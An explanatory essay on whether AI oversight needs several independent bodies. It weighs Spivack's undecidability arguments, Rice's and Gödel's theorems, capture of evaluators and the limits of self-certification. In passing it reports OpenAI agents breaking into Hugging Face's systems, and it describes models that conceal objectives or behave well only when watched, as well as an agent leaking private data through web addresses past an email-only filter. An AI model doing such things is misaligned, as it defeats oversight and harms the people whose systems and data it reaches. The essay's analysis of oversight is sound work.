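# Does AI governance have to be plural? The formal and practical arguments for several oversight bodies

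## What it means to say that oversight must be plural

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking AI systems and the companies that build them, with some power to act on the findings. Debate about who should do this centres on frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many researchers, officials and companies recommend that several organisations share the task, usually for practical reasons. A single testing firm may lack the expertise, a government office may fall behind the technology, and a company that assesses itself has an interest in a favourable result.

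The technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack goes much further than that advice. In *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge*, he writes that the diversity of institutions which people recommend on pragmatic grounds is "structurally required by theorem". By his account, a computer-checked proof rules out any single institution that covers every claim, never errs and misses nothing, so no single global body for AI can be the final judge. In a companion essay, *Why Diversity Is Not Just Good — It Is Structurally Necessary*, he calls the separation of powers "theorem-mandated, not just wise". If he is right, a government that relied on a single AI regulator would be making a logical mistake, which no amount of honesty, money or talent at the regulator could fix.

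On the ordinary view, plurality is wise but optional. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance and the evolution of institutions, lists two advantages of having several overlapping centres of governance. They can find workable rules sooner by trying out different ones, and spreading vetoes among them makes the system harder to manipulate. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons for outside assessment, which helps to "validate safety claims, protect against blind spots". Because these are practical reasons and not theorems, they can be outweighed. If a fifth auditor costs more than its findings are worth, a sensible government does without it.

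### Who does the checking

An oversight body is an organisation that checks an AI system or its developer and can report, certify, refuse or sanction. Oversight is plural when two or more of these bodies check the same developers or systems and none of them controls another.

In late 2026, frontier developers face five kinds of overseer: their own safety teams, outside evaluators, state testing institutes, regulators and courts. A committee of the board sometimes oversees the safety team. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has twice formally requested a delay of models, according to testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). Such committees are rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave only OpenAI and the South Korean firm Naver a score above 25% for having one. Outside evaluators work by agreement with the company. Some are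 embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access approaching that of an employee, as six staff of the nonprofit METR do at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. State institutes test models before release. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026 and had voluntary agreements with all five major US labs, but it had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported. Among regulators, the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits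 from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Courts act after the event. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and asked a judge to order changes in its practices, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported.

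### What an overseer can settle

Verification means establishing, by proof, test or inspection, that a stated claim about a system is true. The claim may be about a model, such as that it will not help a novice make a nerve agent, or about a company, such as that its last training run used no more computing power than it declared. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine AI companies, uses the word in nearly the same way and keeps "evaluation" for measuring and characterising a system.

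An overseer's coverage is the set of claims it can settle. An overseer is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, because a body that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

Counting overseers can mislead because a second overseer may add no coverage. Suppose that one overseer can settle the set of claims C₁ and another the set C₂, and that each works alone and publishes its verdicts. Together they cover the union, C₁ ∪ C₂, which is larger than C₁ only if C₂ contains at least one claim that C₁ lacks. Spivack likewise treats bodies that cover and miss the same claims as effectively one institution for the purposes of his theorem. He also grants, in his companion essay, that a group with diverse coverage can still be collectively wrong.

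An overseer or system self-certifies when it vouches for its own reliability. A regulator does this when it audits its own past decisions, and an AI model does it when it assures its developer that it is safe.

### Four senses of "plural"

People who call for plural oversight may want any of four things, and an arrangement can have one of them without the rest.

In the plainest sense, plural oversight means having more than one oversight body. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for this in a 2026 letter, which suggested that developers give multiple evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

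A further demand is that the bodies be independent, meaning that neither the party under scrutiny nor another overseer controls their funding, appointments, access or publication. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, borrow a test from NASA, where a separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. A lapse in any one of those four areas of independence can lead to capture, in which an overseer's decisions come to favour those it oversees or another interested party. Capture need not involve a bribe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator quoted by Jefferson Public Radio, has heard from evaluators who choose their words carefully because "we want them to let us back in".

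Overseers can also be diverse, meaning that they use different methods, evidence or assumptions and so tend to make different mistakes. One evaluator may attack a model with hostile prompts, another may study its internal computations, and a third may interview the engineers. The opposite of diversity is high error correlation, which means that overseers fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Firms with no ties to one another can have highly correlated errors if they all rely on one benchmark, while a single agency can keep the correlation low by using several methods.

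Oversight also consists of several tasks: making rules, testing models, deciding whether a model may be released, and punishing violations. Dividing functions means giving these tasks to different bodies, as constitutions with checks and balances do. Frontier AI already has a split of this general kind, which Rosenbacke and colleagues think is a bad one. Companies build the models and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything. Dividing functions does not by itself create duplication. A system with one rule-maker, one tester and one judge has three bodies, but it may have no second test to show that the first was poor. When several bodies judge the same question, they need a decision rule that combines their verdicts into one outcome, such as letting any one body block or following the majority. Without one, a developer with three favourable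 reports and one damning report can pick whichever it likes.

All four senses concern the overseers. Researchers at King's College London argue for plurality among the AI systems themselves. The university's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports that they favour an ecosystem of competing systems that balance and correct one another, on the grounds that perfect alignment (making an AI system do exactly what people want) is mathematically impossible. A single regulator could, in principle, oversee the whole ecosystem.

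### Three kinds of "must"

Plurality is formally necessary if it follows from a theorem, whatever the motives of the people involved. One such argument about AI is that certifying systems takes more than one evaluator because no evaluator can correctly settle every safety claim about every possible program. The premise is sound mathematics, but whether the conclusion follows from it is disputed.

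Conditional necessity means that, under stated assumptions, nobody can reach a stated goal without plurality. For example, if a developer may have bought one evaluator, and the public must still learn of a failed safety test, then at least two evaluators have to see the result. The reasoning can be as strict as any proof, but the premises concern people, and the number of evaluators needed depends on those premises. If the developer may have bought up to *f* evaluators, at least *f* + 1 must see the result to ensure that one of them has not been bought, and that one must also be free to publish alone.

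*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a conditional claim with a different goal, legitimate authority over AI systems. Its framework has six dimensions, each a necessary condition for that legitimacy and each drawn from a separate tradition in political theory. The operational requirements include redundancy and institutional diversity. A reader who cares only about accident rates need not accept the goal or the conclusion that depends on it.

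A prudential reason makes plurality advisable on balance, though its drawbacks could outweigh that reason. For example, three testing firms will probably find more faults in a model than one, but will charge about three times as much.

It is easy to slide from one kind of "must" to another, because a single fact can support more than one. *From Firms to Computation* claims that scattered vetoes make a system harder to manipulate. If so, that is a prudential reason for having them. It becomes part of a case for conditional necessity if we add a goal that admits no exceptions, such as that no single bribe may ever hide a failed test. Spivack moves in the other direction, from theorems to lessons about conduct. One of his lessons for AI governance is that a body which cannot hear dissent eventually loses the ability to tell error from disloyalty. That may well be true, but it is a claim about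 how officials treat their critics, so support for it would have to come from the record of actual institutions.

### Three test cases

Three simple arrangements help to keep all this apart.

In the case of the rival teams, one regulator runs several internal teams that use different methods and compete to find faults. One director appoints them, funds them and decides which findings to release. This is a single oversight body, so the oversight is not plural. Yet if the teams cover C₁, C₂ and C₃, the regulator can settle everything that three separate agencies with the same staff and access could. Someone who wants plurality only for coverage therefore has no reason to object to the rival teams, but someone who fears a corrupt director does.

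In the case of the ten auditors, the firms have separate owners but all run the same test suite. The union of ten copies of C is C, so if the suite has no test for a model that behaves well only while someone is watching, all ten firms will pass such a model. The extra nine firms still guard against one that runs the tests incorrectly or sells its verdict.

In the case of the four assessors, four organisations each examine a different part of one company. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 are a real counterpart. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, Goodfire analyses models during training runs, METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.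 The real division is less clean than the imaginary one. For instance, the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give both Apollo and METR some access to monitoring records. In the pure case, coverage is wide, but each part of the company has only one assessor, and if that assessor errs or gives way, none of the other three is examining that part. Nobody checks a claim that falls outside all four parts. OpenAI's terms focus this first phase on training and internal use, which leaves most questions about how the public uses released models to others.

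| Test case | Oversight bodies | Independent of one another | Diverse methods | Divided functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival teams | One | No | Yes | Only inside the regulator |
| Ten auditors | Ten | Yes | No | No, all ten test |
| Four assessors | Four | Yes | Usually | No, they divide the subject matter |

### The form of an argument for necessity

Anyone who argues that oversight must be plural, in the formal or the conditional sense, has to identify a limit on what one overseer can do, then explain why several overseers escape that limit and why they must be separate organisations.

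It is easy to show that a single overseer has limits. It may lack expertise, be open to capture, or be unable to certify itself. It may also face questions that are undecidable in the mathematical sense, meaning that no procedure can answer them correctly in every case.

Whether several overseers can escape a limit that binds one is a harder question, because it depends on the kind of limit. Adding overseers readily helps with a lack of expertise, since a chemist and a security engineer can settle more together than either can alone. It may not help with undecidability at all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) starts from the same area of mathematics as Spivack but reaches the much bleaker conclusion that each further overseer set above the last inherits the same obstruction, so "stacking further overseers does not terminate".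 Spivack recommends placing bodies with different coverage side by side rather than stacking them, but he still needs to explain why the obstruction would not apply to them.

People most often leave out the step of showing that the overseers must be separate organisations. Several minds or methods may be indispensable and still work within one organisation, as the rival teams do. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to be rigorously independent of the companies they audit, suggest subcontracting and consortia where one auditing organisation lacks the range of skills. So a shortage of expertise can be a reason to involve more people without being a reason to have more oversight bodies that are independent of one another. The case for separate organisations usually has to rest on control over money, appointments and publication, because whoever controls these for all the teams can silence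 them all.

The bribery example contains all three. The developer may have bribed one evaluator, but a second, unbribed evaluator can still publish the failed test. The two must be separate organisations, because a bribed director who controlled both could suppress both reports. The argument assumes that the developer has bribed at most one evaluator. If it may have bribed both, the argument for having two fails, because there may be no one left to publish the failed test.

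## Undecidability and the claim that no single judge can suffice

Spivack's argument starts from a fact about computer programs rather than, like the bribery argument, from what people might do. That fact is the undecidability of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but whether it bears on the number of regulators depends on exactly what it rules out.

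### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether the program will stop on that input. If such a procedure, H, existed, we could use it to write a program, D, that takes the text of a program *p* as its input. D uses H to check whether *p* would stop if given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, H's output is about D itself, so a yes makes D loop and a no makes D stop. H is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

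In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from stopping to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. A property concerns behaviour if two programs that always respond identically must either both have it or both lack it, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 internal states. Safety is a property of behaviour because it concerns what a system does, so the theorem applies to it.

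The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. Suppose that a checker S correctly sorts every program into safe and unsafe. A program that runs forever without doing anything is presumably safe. Let U be some unsafe program. To find out whether a program *p* stops on an input *x*, write a third program, T, which silently runs *p* on *x* and then, if that run ever ends, does whatever U does. If *p* never stops, T never does anything, so it is safe. If *p* stops, T behaves exactly like U, so it is unsafe. The verdict of S on T would therefore reveal whether *p* stops, and no procedure can do that for every *p* and *x*. (If the definition of safety makes a silent program unsafe, put a safe program in place of U and the same argument works.)

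The theorem rules out a single procedure that judges every program correctly, but it does not imply that any particular program is beyond judgement. Any given program is either safe or unsafe, so either a procedure that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" judges it correctly, and the difficulty is knowing which.

### What these theorems leave possible

A regulator usually has to judge a particular model rather than every possible program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle a safety property of any one fixed, finite system. A language model with fixed weights and limited input and output length is such a system, leaving aside any tools and outside memory it may use, so Rice's theorem does not make its safety undecidable.

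The search would still be hopeless in practice. In *The Two Boundaries*, a paper on controlling the actions of AI agents, McCann (2026) estimates that the number of cases to check grows as *M*^(*NK*) for an agent with *N* tools, *M* possible settings and *K* steps. Ten tools, ten settings and five steps give 10⁵⁰ cases, more than the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions that Gumbau Mezquita gives for chess.

Researchers disagree about how much finiteness helps. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem goes away if developers build only finite systems that are guaranteed to halt, since a checker could in principle examine those exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. So there is no general way to extend a certificate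 for today's system to every finite system it might turn itself into. He is right, but a regulator that licenses one version at a time doesn't need such a certificate. It can require the developer to stop and apply again whenever the system changes, though this causes delay.

An overseer can also decline to answer. For example, to guarantee that programs stop, a checker could certify only those that contain no loops and never call themselves. This checker is sound because it never certifies a program that runs forever, but it is incomplete because it fails to certify many programs whose loops do end. Rice's theorem does not rule out such checkers, and engineers use more refined ones to prove properties of particular programs.

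An evaluator can also run tests with a fixed limit, such as 10,000 inputs for a million steps each, and report truthfully what happened. The report supports claims only about those runs. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a program that behaves properly on every input the evaluator will check and improperly on all others. But the construction depends on knowing the evaluator's inputs in advance. An evaluator who draws fresh inputs at random from a much larger range would catch that program almost at once. If a model misbehaves on 1% of inputs, the probability that 500 random tests all miss the fault is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But the same number of tests will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs on only one input in a million.

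### Spivack's four results

Spivack's argument about institutions comes from Papers 31 and 40 of a 93-paper series. In *Full Abstracts*, Spivack defines an institution as a protocol with several roles, each with its own coverage, and a decision rule that combines their verdicts. The rule must be "admissible", meaning that if every role abstains on a claim, the institution does too.

Spivack calls his best-known result "no universal final judge". An institution is total if it returns a verdict on every claim. Under two technical premises, no institution can be total, sound and complete for a non-trivial family of claims. Roughly, the premises require that for any available judging procedure, someone can write a program that runs the procedure on the program itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict says. D does the same with H, and Spivack traces his proof back to the halting problem.

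Under the *k*-role lower bound, if the claims fall into *k* separate parts and each role can settle claims in only one part, an institution needs at least *k* roles to cover all the claims.

In Paper 31, Spivack shows that a group can certify more than any one of its members, but not if all the members have the same coverage. Paper 40 similarly claims that robustness can improve only if at least two roles differ.

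The last obstacle is what he calls the meta-barrier. If we treat the group and its rule for combining verdicts as one system, and that system is rich enough to pose questions about its own procedures, then the group, like each of its members, cannot correctly certify every claim about itself.

Spivack's case for plural oversight draws on the first three of these.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

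Spivack publishes this work himself, and his *Table of Contents* directs readers to copies on Zenodo, a public repository that does not peer-review uploads. It is unclear whether any logician outside the programme has reviewed Papers 31 and 40, so the main evidence for the proofs is that a computer has checked them.

The software is Lean, a proof assistant. A mathematician writes definitions, premises and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program verifies each step. The word "sorry" marks a step left unproved. In *Introducing My Formal Research Program*, Spivack describes all 93 papers as machine-verified, but his abstracts list a few gaps: three in Paper 39, on probability, and one in an example for Paper 49, which shares a code library with Paper 40. He reports none in Papers 31 and 40 themselves, and the code is public, so other people can rerun the check.

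A successful check is strong evidence that the conclusions follow from the premises as Spivack wrote them in code, but it is no evidence that the premises are true of courts, regulators or AI companies. For example, Paper 55 in the same series offers a "formal dissolution of the hard problem of consciousness", also with a Lean proof. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from Spivack's definition of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, but it cannot confirm that the definition captures what pain feels like. Similarly, it cannot confirm that a real regulator is a set of roles with fixed coverage that never certifies a false claim.

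Spivack accepts this limit in general terms. In the record for an overview of the series, Spivack says that the machine-checked results depend on the premises used in the formalisation. In another record, Spivack warns that "Not every sentence is a Lean proposition" and distinguishes theorems from interpretation. The claim that AI governance needs several institutions is an interpretation, so it needs its own argument.

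### A committee of judges is also a judge

Suppose that a committee has *n* judges, J₁ to Jₙ, each an algorithm that takes a program and answers "safe" or "unsafe". A voting rule V, which is also an algorithm, turns their answers into one verdict. The committee's verdict on a program *p* is then

J(*p*) = V(J₁(*p*), …, Jₙ(*p*)).

The combined judge J is itself an algorithm, since it consists of running the *n* judges in turn and applying the rule. By Rice's theorem, J is wrong about some program. This holds for any *n*, however much the judges' methods differ and whoever employs them.

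Even if its judges may abstain on hard cases, a committee of judges that never err must leave some programs undecided, just as a single such judge must. Suppose that for every program, at least one judge gave an answer. We could then run all the judges side by side and accept the first answer, which would give us a single algorithm that is right about every program, and no such algorithm can exist.

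A committee could consist of the two trivial procedures from earlier, one that always answers "safe" and one that always answers "unsafe". For any program, one of them is right. But no algorithm can always pick the right one, because that algorithm would solve the undecidable problem by itself.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that stacking overseers fails because an overseer able to follow everything a general AI might do must be as expressive as that AI, which makes the overseer's own reliability undecidable. The same limit applies to overseers placed side by side, because together they amount to one judge.

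Spivack concedes part of this with his meta-barrier, which he states for a group that tries to certify itself. That problem has its own literature, going back to Kurt Gödel. The committee argument is broader because it covers claims about any program. If Rice's theorem rules out one global AI regulator as the final judge, it also rules out a hundred regulators with an agreed way of combining their verdicts.

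A defender of Spivack might answer that institutions are not algorithms, because regulators hire new people, demand new evidence and revise their idea of what counts as safe. If so, Rice's theorem does not apply to a single regulator, and the objection to having only one disappears. Spivack would find this hard to dispute, because in Paper 22 he argues that observers carry out a kind of selection that no algorithm could perform in every case. If a regulator's staff are observers in this sense, his argument is a reason to doubt that even one regulator is an algorithm.

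His theorem is more general than Rice's, so he has one more possible defense. The theorem applies to any class of procedures that meets the two technical premises, and such a class might include more than algorithms. But someone would have to show that real institutions meet those premises, and then explain why each institution belongs to the class while a group of them, together with its voting rule, does not. It is hard to see what the explanation could be, since departments of one regulator can learn from events and argue with one another just as separate regulators can.

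The phrase "final judge" makes the result sound more relevant to politics than it is. A supreme court is final because no other court may overturn its rulings, even if it makes mistakes and declines to hear some cases. The theorem rules out a judge that answers every question and is never wrong. Someone who wants a single global AI regulator can accept the theorem if they concede that the regulator will sometimes err or say that it does not know.

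### Six claims and three roles

The *k*-role bound looks more promising, because it gives a number. Suppose that a regulator has to settle six claims about an AI company:

1. Nobody can copy the model's weights without the approval of two employees.
2. The company records every access to the weights.
3. The model will not give a novice working instructions for a nerve agent.
4. The model will not help a novice to grow a dangerous virus.
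5. The latest training run used no more computing power than the company declared.
6. The company carried out no undeclared training runs.

Claims 1 and 2 need a security engineer, 3 and 4 a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, and 5 and 6 an expert on computing records. If each expert can settle only the two claims in their own field, two experts can settle at most four claims, so settling all six takes three. The same reasoning proves the general case. If the claims fall into *k* parts and each role can settle claims in at most one part, fewer than *k* roles leave at least one part with no claims settled.

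The answer is three because we assumed that no expert could work outside one field. Change the assumption and the number changes with it.

| What one role can cover | Fewest roles for all six claims | Fewest organisations |
|---|---|---|
| The two claims in one field | Three | One |
| Any three claims | Two | One |
| All six claims | One | One |

The last column matters more for governance. A single regulator can employ all three experts, just as it can run the rival teams, and the bound allows this. Spivack defines an institution as a protocol with several roles, so in the example his theorem implies that an institution needs three roles, not that the world needs three institutions. He blurs this distinction when he introduces the bound by asking "how many distinct institutions or roles are required". Neither the bound nor the halting problem gives a reason to divide the roles among separate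 institutions.

The bound also doesn't depend on undecidability. The example has only six claims and assumes that the three experts can settle them. Where Rice's theorem applies, no number of roles gives full coverage, so the bound sets a minimum for something nobody can achieve. Spivack's argument relies on the undecidability result to rule out a single judge and on the *k*-role bound to show that several roles would succeed. But several roles also fail where the undecidability result applies. In domains where several roles do succeed, one institution can hold them all.

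Still, Spivack is right that adding overseers with identical coverage, like the ten auditors, doesn't let a group certify anything more. Here, adding a second security engineer leaves the group covering two claims, while adding a weapons specialist raises the total to four, more than either expert covers alone.

Spivack's popular account overstates the condition by claiming that only "genuinely non-overlapping coverage sets" can bring an improvement. The abstract of Paper 31 correctly requires only that the sets not be identical. An overseer who covers claims 1, 2 and 3 overlaps with one who covers 3 and 4, yet together they cover four claims. Sets that differ can still fail to bring any gain, as when one overseer covers claims 1 and 2 and another covers 1, 2 and 3. The group does better than every member only if no member already covers everything the group does.

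All of this assumes that each overseer is sound within its coverage. Real overseers make mistakes, so a second security engineer may still be worth having if the two tend to make different errors.

### Other conclusions from limits on verification

Several recent authors accept that verification has severe limits but do not recommend more overseers. McCann, who relies on the same theorem as Spivack, describes an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks only the emails. The agent could leak private data through the browser by putting it in a web address. He argues that adding filters would never fully solve the problem, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether its actions will comply with a policy.

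McCann's remedy is to stop trying to predict what the program will do. The program would have no direct access to the outside world and could only submit requests in a fixed format, which a single boundary would grant or refuse. A computer can always check whether a request carries the required permission, however complicated the program that produced it. McCann also has machine-checked proofs of 454 theorems, written in another proof assistant, Rocq. He starts from Rice's theorem and arrives at a single boundary that every request must pass through.

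A gate of this kind ensures that a policy applies, but McCann grants that the policy may be bad. In his example, the boundary would receive the request to open the web address, but it would still need a rule for recognising private data in the address, or a blunt rule barring any agent with access to the database from browsing. People have to write these rules, and McCann leaves open whether one organisation or several should do so.

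Developers can also restrict what programs can express. McCann notes that if an agent may use only a sufficiently limited language, an algorithm may be able to decide whether the agent complies with a policy, though the agent will be less capable. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. In his view, each of the usual containment methods limits the system's freedom to modify itself, slows approval or makes the guarantee less exact.

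In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that computing time is the obstacle to verifying AI safety, because the problem is coNP-complete even when the standard allows some error. A single catastrophic response proves that a system is unsafe, but proving that it is safe may require checking an enormous number of inputs, and nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases for problems of this kind. Yao sees three options: limit what AI can do, accept some risk that verification can't rule out, or find approaches to safety that don't depend on this sort of verification.

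More overseers would do little about such an obstacle. If a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and 1,024 organisations divide them equally, each still has 2⁹⁰ to check, or about 10²⁷. But coNP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and software often solves ordinary instances of very hard problems quickly. Yao's result therefore casts much more doubt on guarantees that cover every system and every input than on a careful check of one system.

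Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that the problem lies in the evidence. A model that conceals an objective throughout its tests produces the same record as a model with no hidden objective, so a model's answers alone cannot show which kind it is, however many tests it passes. Seth and Sankarapu examined seven laws, guidelines and agreements in detail, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, and found that each contained at least one claim that outside evaluators could not check with their routine access.

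As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose letting evaluators look inside the model, for example with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its internal activity. In one experiment they cite, such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They do not claim that these methods can settle the matter yet, since research on the internal workings of models is still immature. They would start by adding such methods to the voluntary access that evaluators already have, rather than by creating new institutions.

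On this view, a single evaluator who could examine a model's internal activity might find what all ten auditors had missed. Some evaluators are starting to get that kind of access. Seth and Sankarapu based their assessment on the agreements of 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI arranged for Goodfire to analyse its models during training.

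## Why an overseer cannot certify itself, and what that requires

Better access helps an evaluator judge a model, but the public still needs a reason to trust the evaluator. Most people would give little weight to an evaluator's claim that its own work is reliable, even if it had reviewed that work, and a famous theorem in mathematics seems to support their doubt.

### Gödel's second theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that certain mathematical theories cannot prove their own consistency. A theory here is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction.

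The theorem has conditions, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out. The theory must be consistent, an algorithm must be able to recognise its axioms, and it must contain enough arithmetic to encode its own sentences and proofs as numbers. Write □*A* for the formula that expresses "the theory proves *A*". This formula must have three properties:

1. If the theory proves *A*, it also proves □*A*.
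2. The theory proves that if □(*A* → *B*) and □*A*, then □*B*.
3. The theory proves that if □*A*, then □□*A*.

Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, meets these conditions if it is consistent. So does ZFC, a set theory strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. Some very weak theories do not meet them, and the logician Dan Willard found a few of these that prove their own consistency.

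Gödel's proof uses a sentence, G, which is equivalent within the theory to "the theory does not prove G". If the theory proved G, then by the first property it would also prove □G, which contradicts G. So a consistent theory does not prove G. The theory can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if the theory is consistent, it does not prove G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove that it does not prove G. That statement is equivalent to G, so the theory would prove G, which a consistent theory cannot do.

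Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would give someone who doubted the theory no reason to trust it. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so the doubter would expect to see the same proof whether or not the theory was consistent.

### Why two theories cannot vouch for each other

A different theory can prove that ZFC is consistent. The simplest example is Peano arithmetic with "ZFC is consistent" added as an axiom. The essay *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* points out that this theory is neither stronger nor weaker than ZFC, because each proves things that the other cannot. The outside theory must prove something that ZFC cannot, since otherwise ZFC could prove its own consistency.

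A proof that assumes its conclusion persuades nobody. More useful proofs bring in another kind of reasoning, as Gerhard Gentzen did when he used a principle about infinite orderings to prove Peano arithmetic consistent. Even then, proving a theory consistent doesn't show that it is sound. If ZFC is consistent, adding the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" produces a theory that is still consistent but not sound.

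Suppose that two consistent theories, A and B, both meet Gödel's conditions and each proves the other consistent. Con(A) stands for "A is consistent". A contradiction follows in six steps.

1. B proves Con(A). A proof is a finite object that anyone can check by arithmetic, so A can prove that B proves Con(A).
2. If A were inconsistent, some finite derivation would show it, and B could check that derivation. So A can prove: "if A is inconsistent, B proves that A is inconsistent".
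3. From steps 1 and 2, A can prove: "if A is inconsistent, B proves both that A is consistent and that it is not", which would make B inconsistent.
4. Turning this round, A can prove: "if B is consistent, so is A".
5. By assumption, A proves Con(B). Together with step 4, this gives A a proof of Con(A).
6. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory of this kind has no such proof. So A and B cannot both be consistent and vouch for each other.

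Adding more theories does not help. The same reasoning shows that if A proves B consistent and B proves C consistent, then A can prove C consistent. If C also proved A consistent, A and C would each prove the other consistent, which we have just ruled out. The same argument rules out a circle of any length.

Formal trust therefore runs in one direction, from a theory to the theories it certifies, and the theory at the top has no certificate from those below. Mathematicians who trust ZFC do so largely because its axioms seem true to them, and the paper *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* predicts that most of them will probably never regard any argument for its consistency as definitive. Applied to overseers, Gödel's result gives a hierarchy rather than a community of equals.

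### What carries over to institutions

A regulator relies on documents, tests, interviews and the threat of penalties rather than formal proof, and it can gather evidence about its own reliability. For example, it could count how many of the models it cleared two years ago went on to cause harms it had ruled out. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, nor does it prevent two regulators from reviewing each other's files.

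The point about worthless certificates does carry over, but it concerns evidence and needs no theorem. Spivack observes in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* that any system, aligned or not, can produce the statement "I am aligned". A certificate is informative only if a bad overseer is less likely than a good one to obtain it. Suppose a reliable regulator passes the two-year review 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30%. If we start with even odds, a pass should raise our confidence that the regulator is reliable to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

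The regulator controls its own review, so it can choose which models to include, what counts as harm and whether to publish. If that freedom lets an unreliable regulator pass 90% of the time, as often as a reliable one, a pass leaves our confidence at 50%. An outside checker is valuable because it can set the questions in advance and publish the answers.

### The rule against judging one's own case

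Lawyers have a much older version of this worry. Orth (2023) traces the maxim that no one can be judge in their own cause to the *Corpus Juris Civilis*, a compilation of Roman law, and links it to the right to an impartial judge. The rule guards against bias, which even a judge who reasons flawlessly may have if they own shares in a company whose case they hear. It does not exclude a judge with no stake for reasoning badly. Daly, in *Administrative Law Values III*, quotes a distinction between impartiality, which is how a tribunal approaches its cases, and independence, which is the structure that secures impartiality.

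Because the rule rests on bias, lawyers can make exceptions to it. Under the "rule of necessity", which Bayer (2007) explains in an article of that name, judges may hear a case despite their own interest in it if virtually every other available judge shares that interest and nobody else could hear the case. One American court wrote that "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". If the rule rested on a logical impossibility instead, necessity could not justify an exception.

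The exceptions may be more common than the maxim suggests. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) calls the maxim "a misleading half-truth", because public law often lets officials and institutions judge the extent of their own powers. He thinks impartiality must sometimes give way to other goods, including expertise. AI oversight faces that trade-off sharply. If nearly everyone able to examine a frontier model has worked for a frontier developer, a strict ban on past ties would leave few qualified examiners.

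### Who guards the guardians?

If every overseer needs an outside checker, each checker seems to need one too, without end. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. About five centuries earlier, a character in one of Plato's dialogues called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) agrees that an endless series of guardians would make enforcement impossible, since "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But he thinks the series often stops. It can end with a machine, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit, or with people he calls intervenors, who have both the integrity and the power to correct those below them.

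The series of guardians can end even without people of unusual integrity. In one of Hurwicz's examples, corrupt police answer to elected supervisors, and voters can remove those supervisors, although the police in turn guard the voters. In another, agency officials took bribes and passed a share up to their superiors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting. Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to believe that the judicial officials acted from self-interest, since the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

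He also describes three guards. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. This circle works if being watched makes a guard behave honestly, which it may well do. Formal theories cannot form such a circle, because a theory does not become consistent by being examined within another theory.

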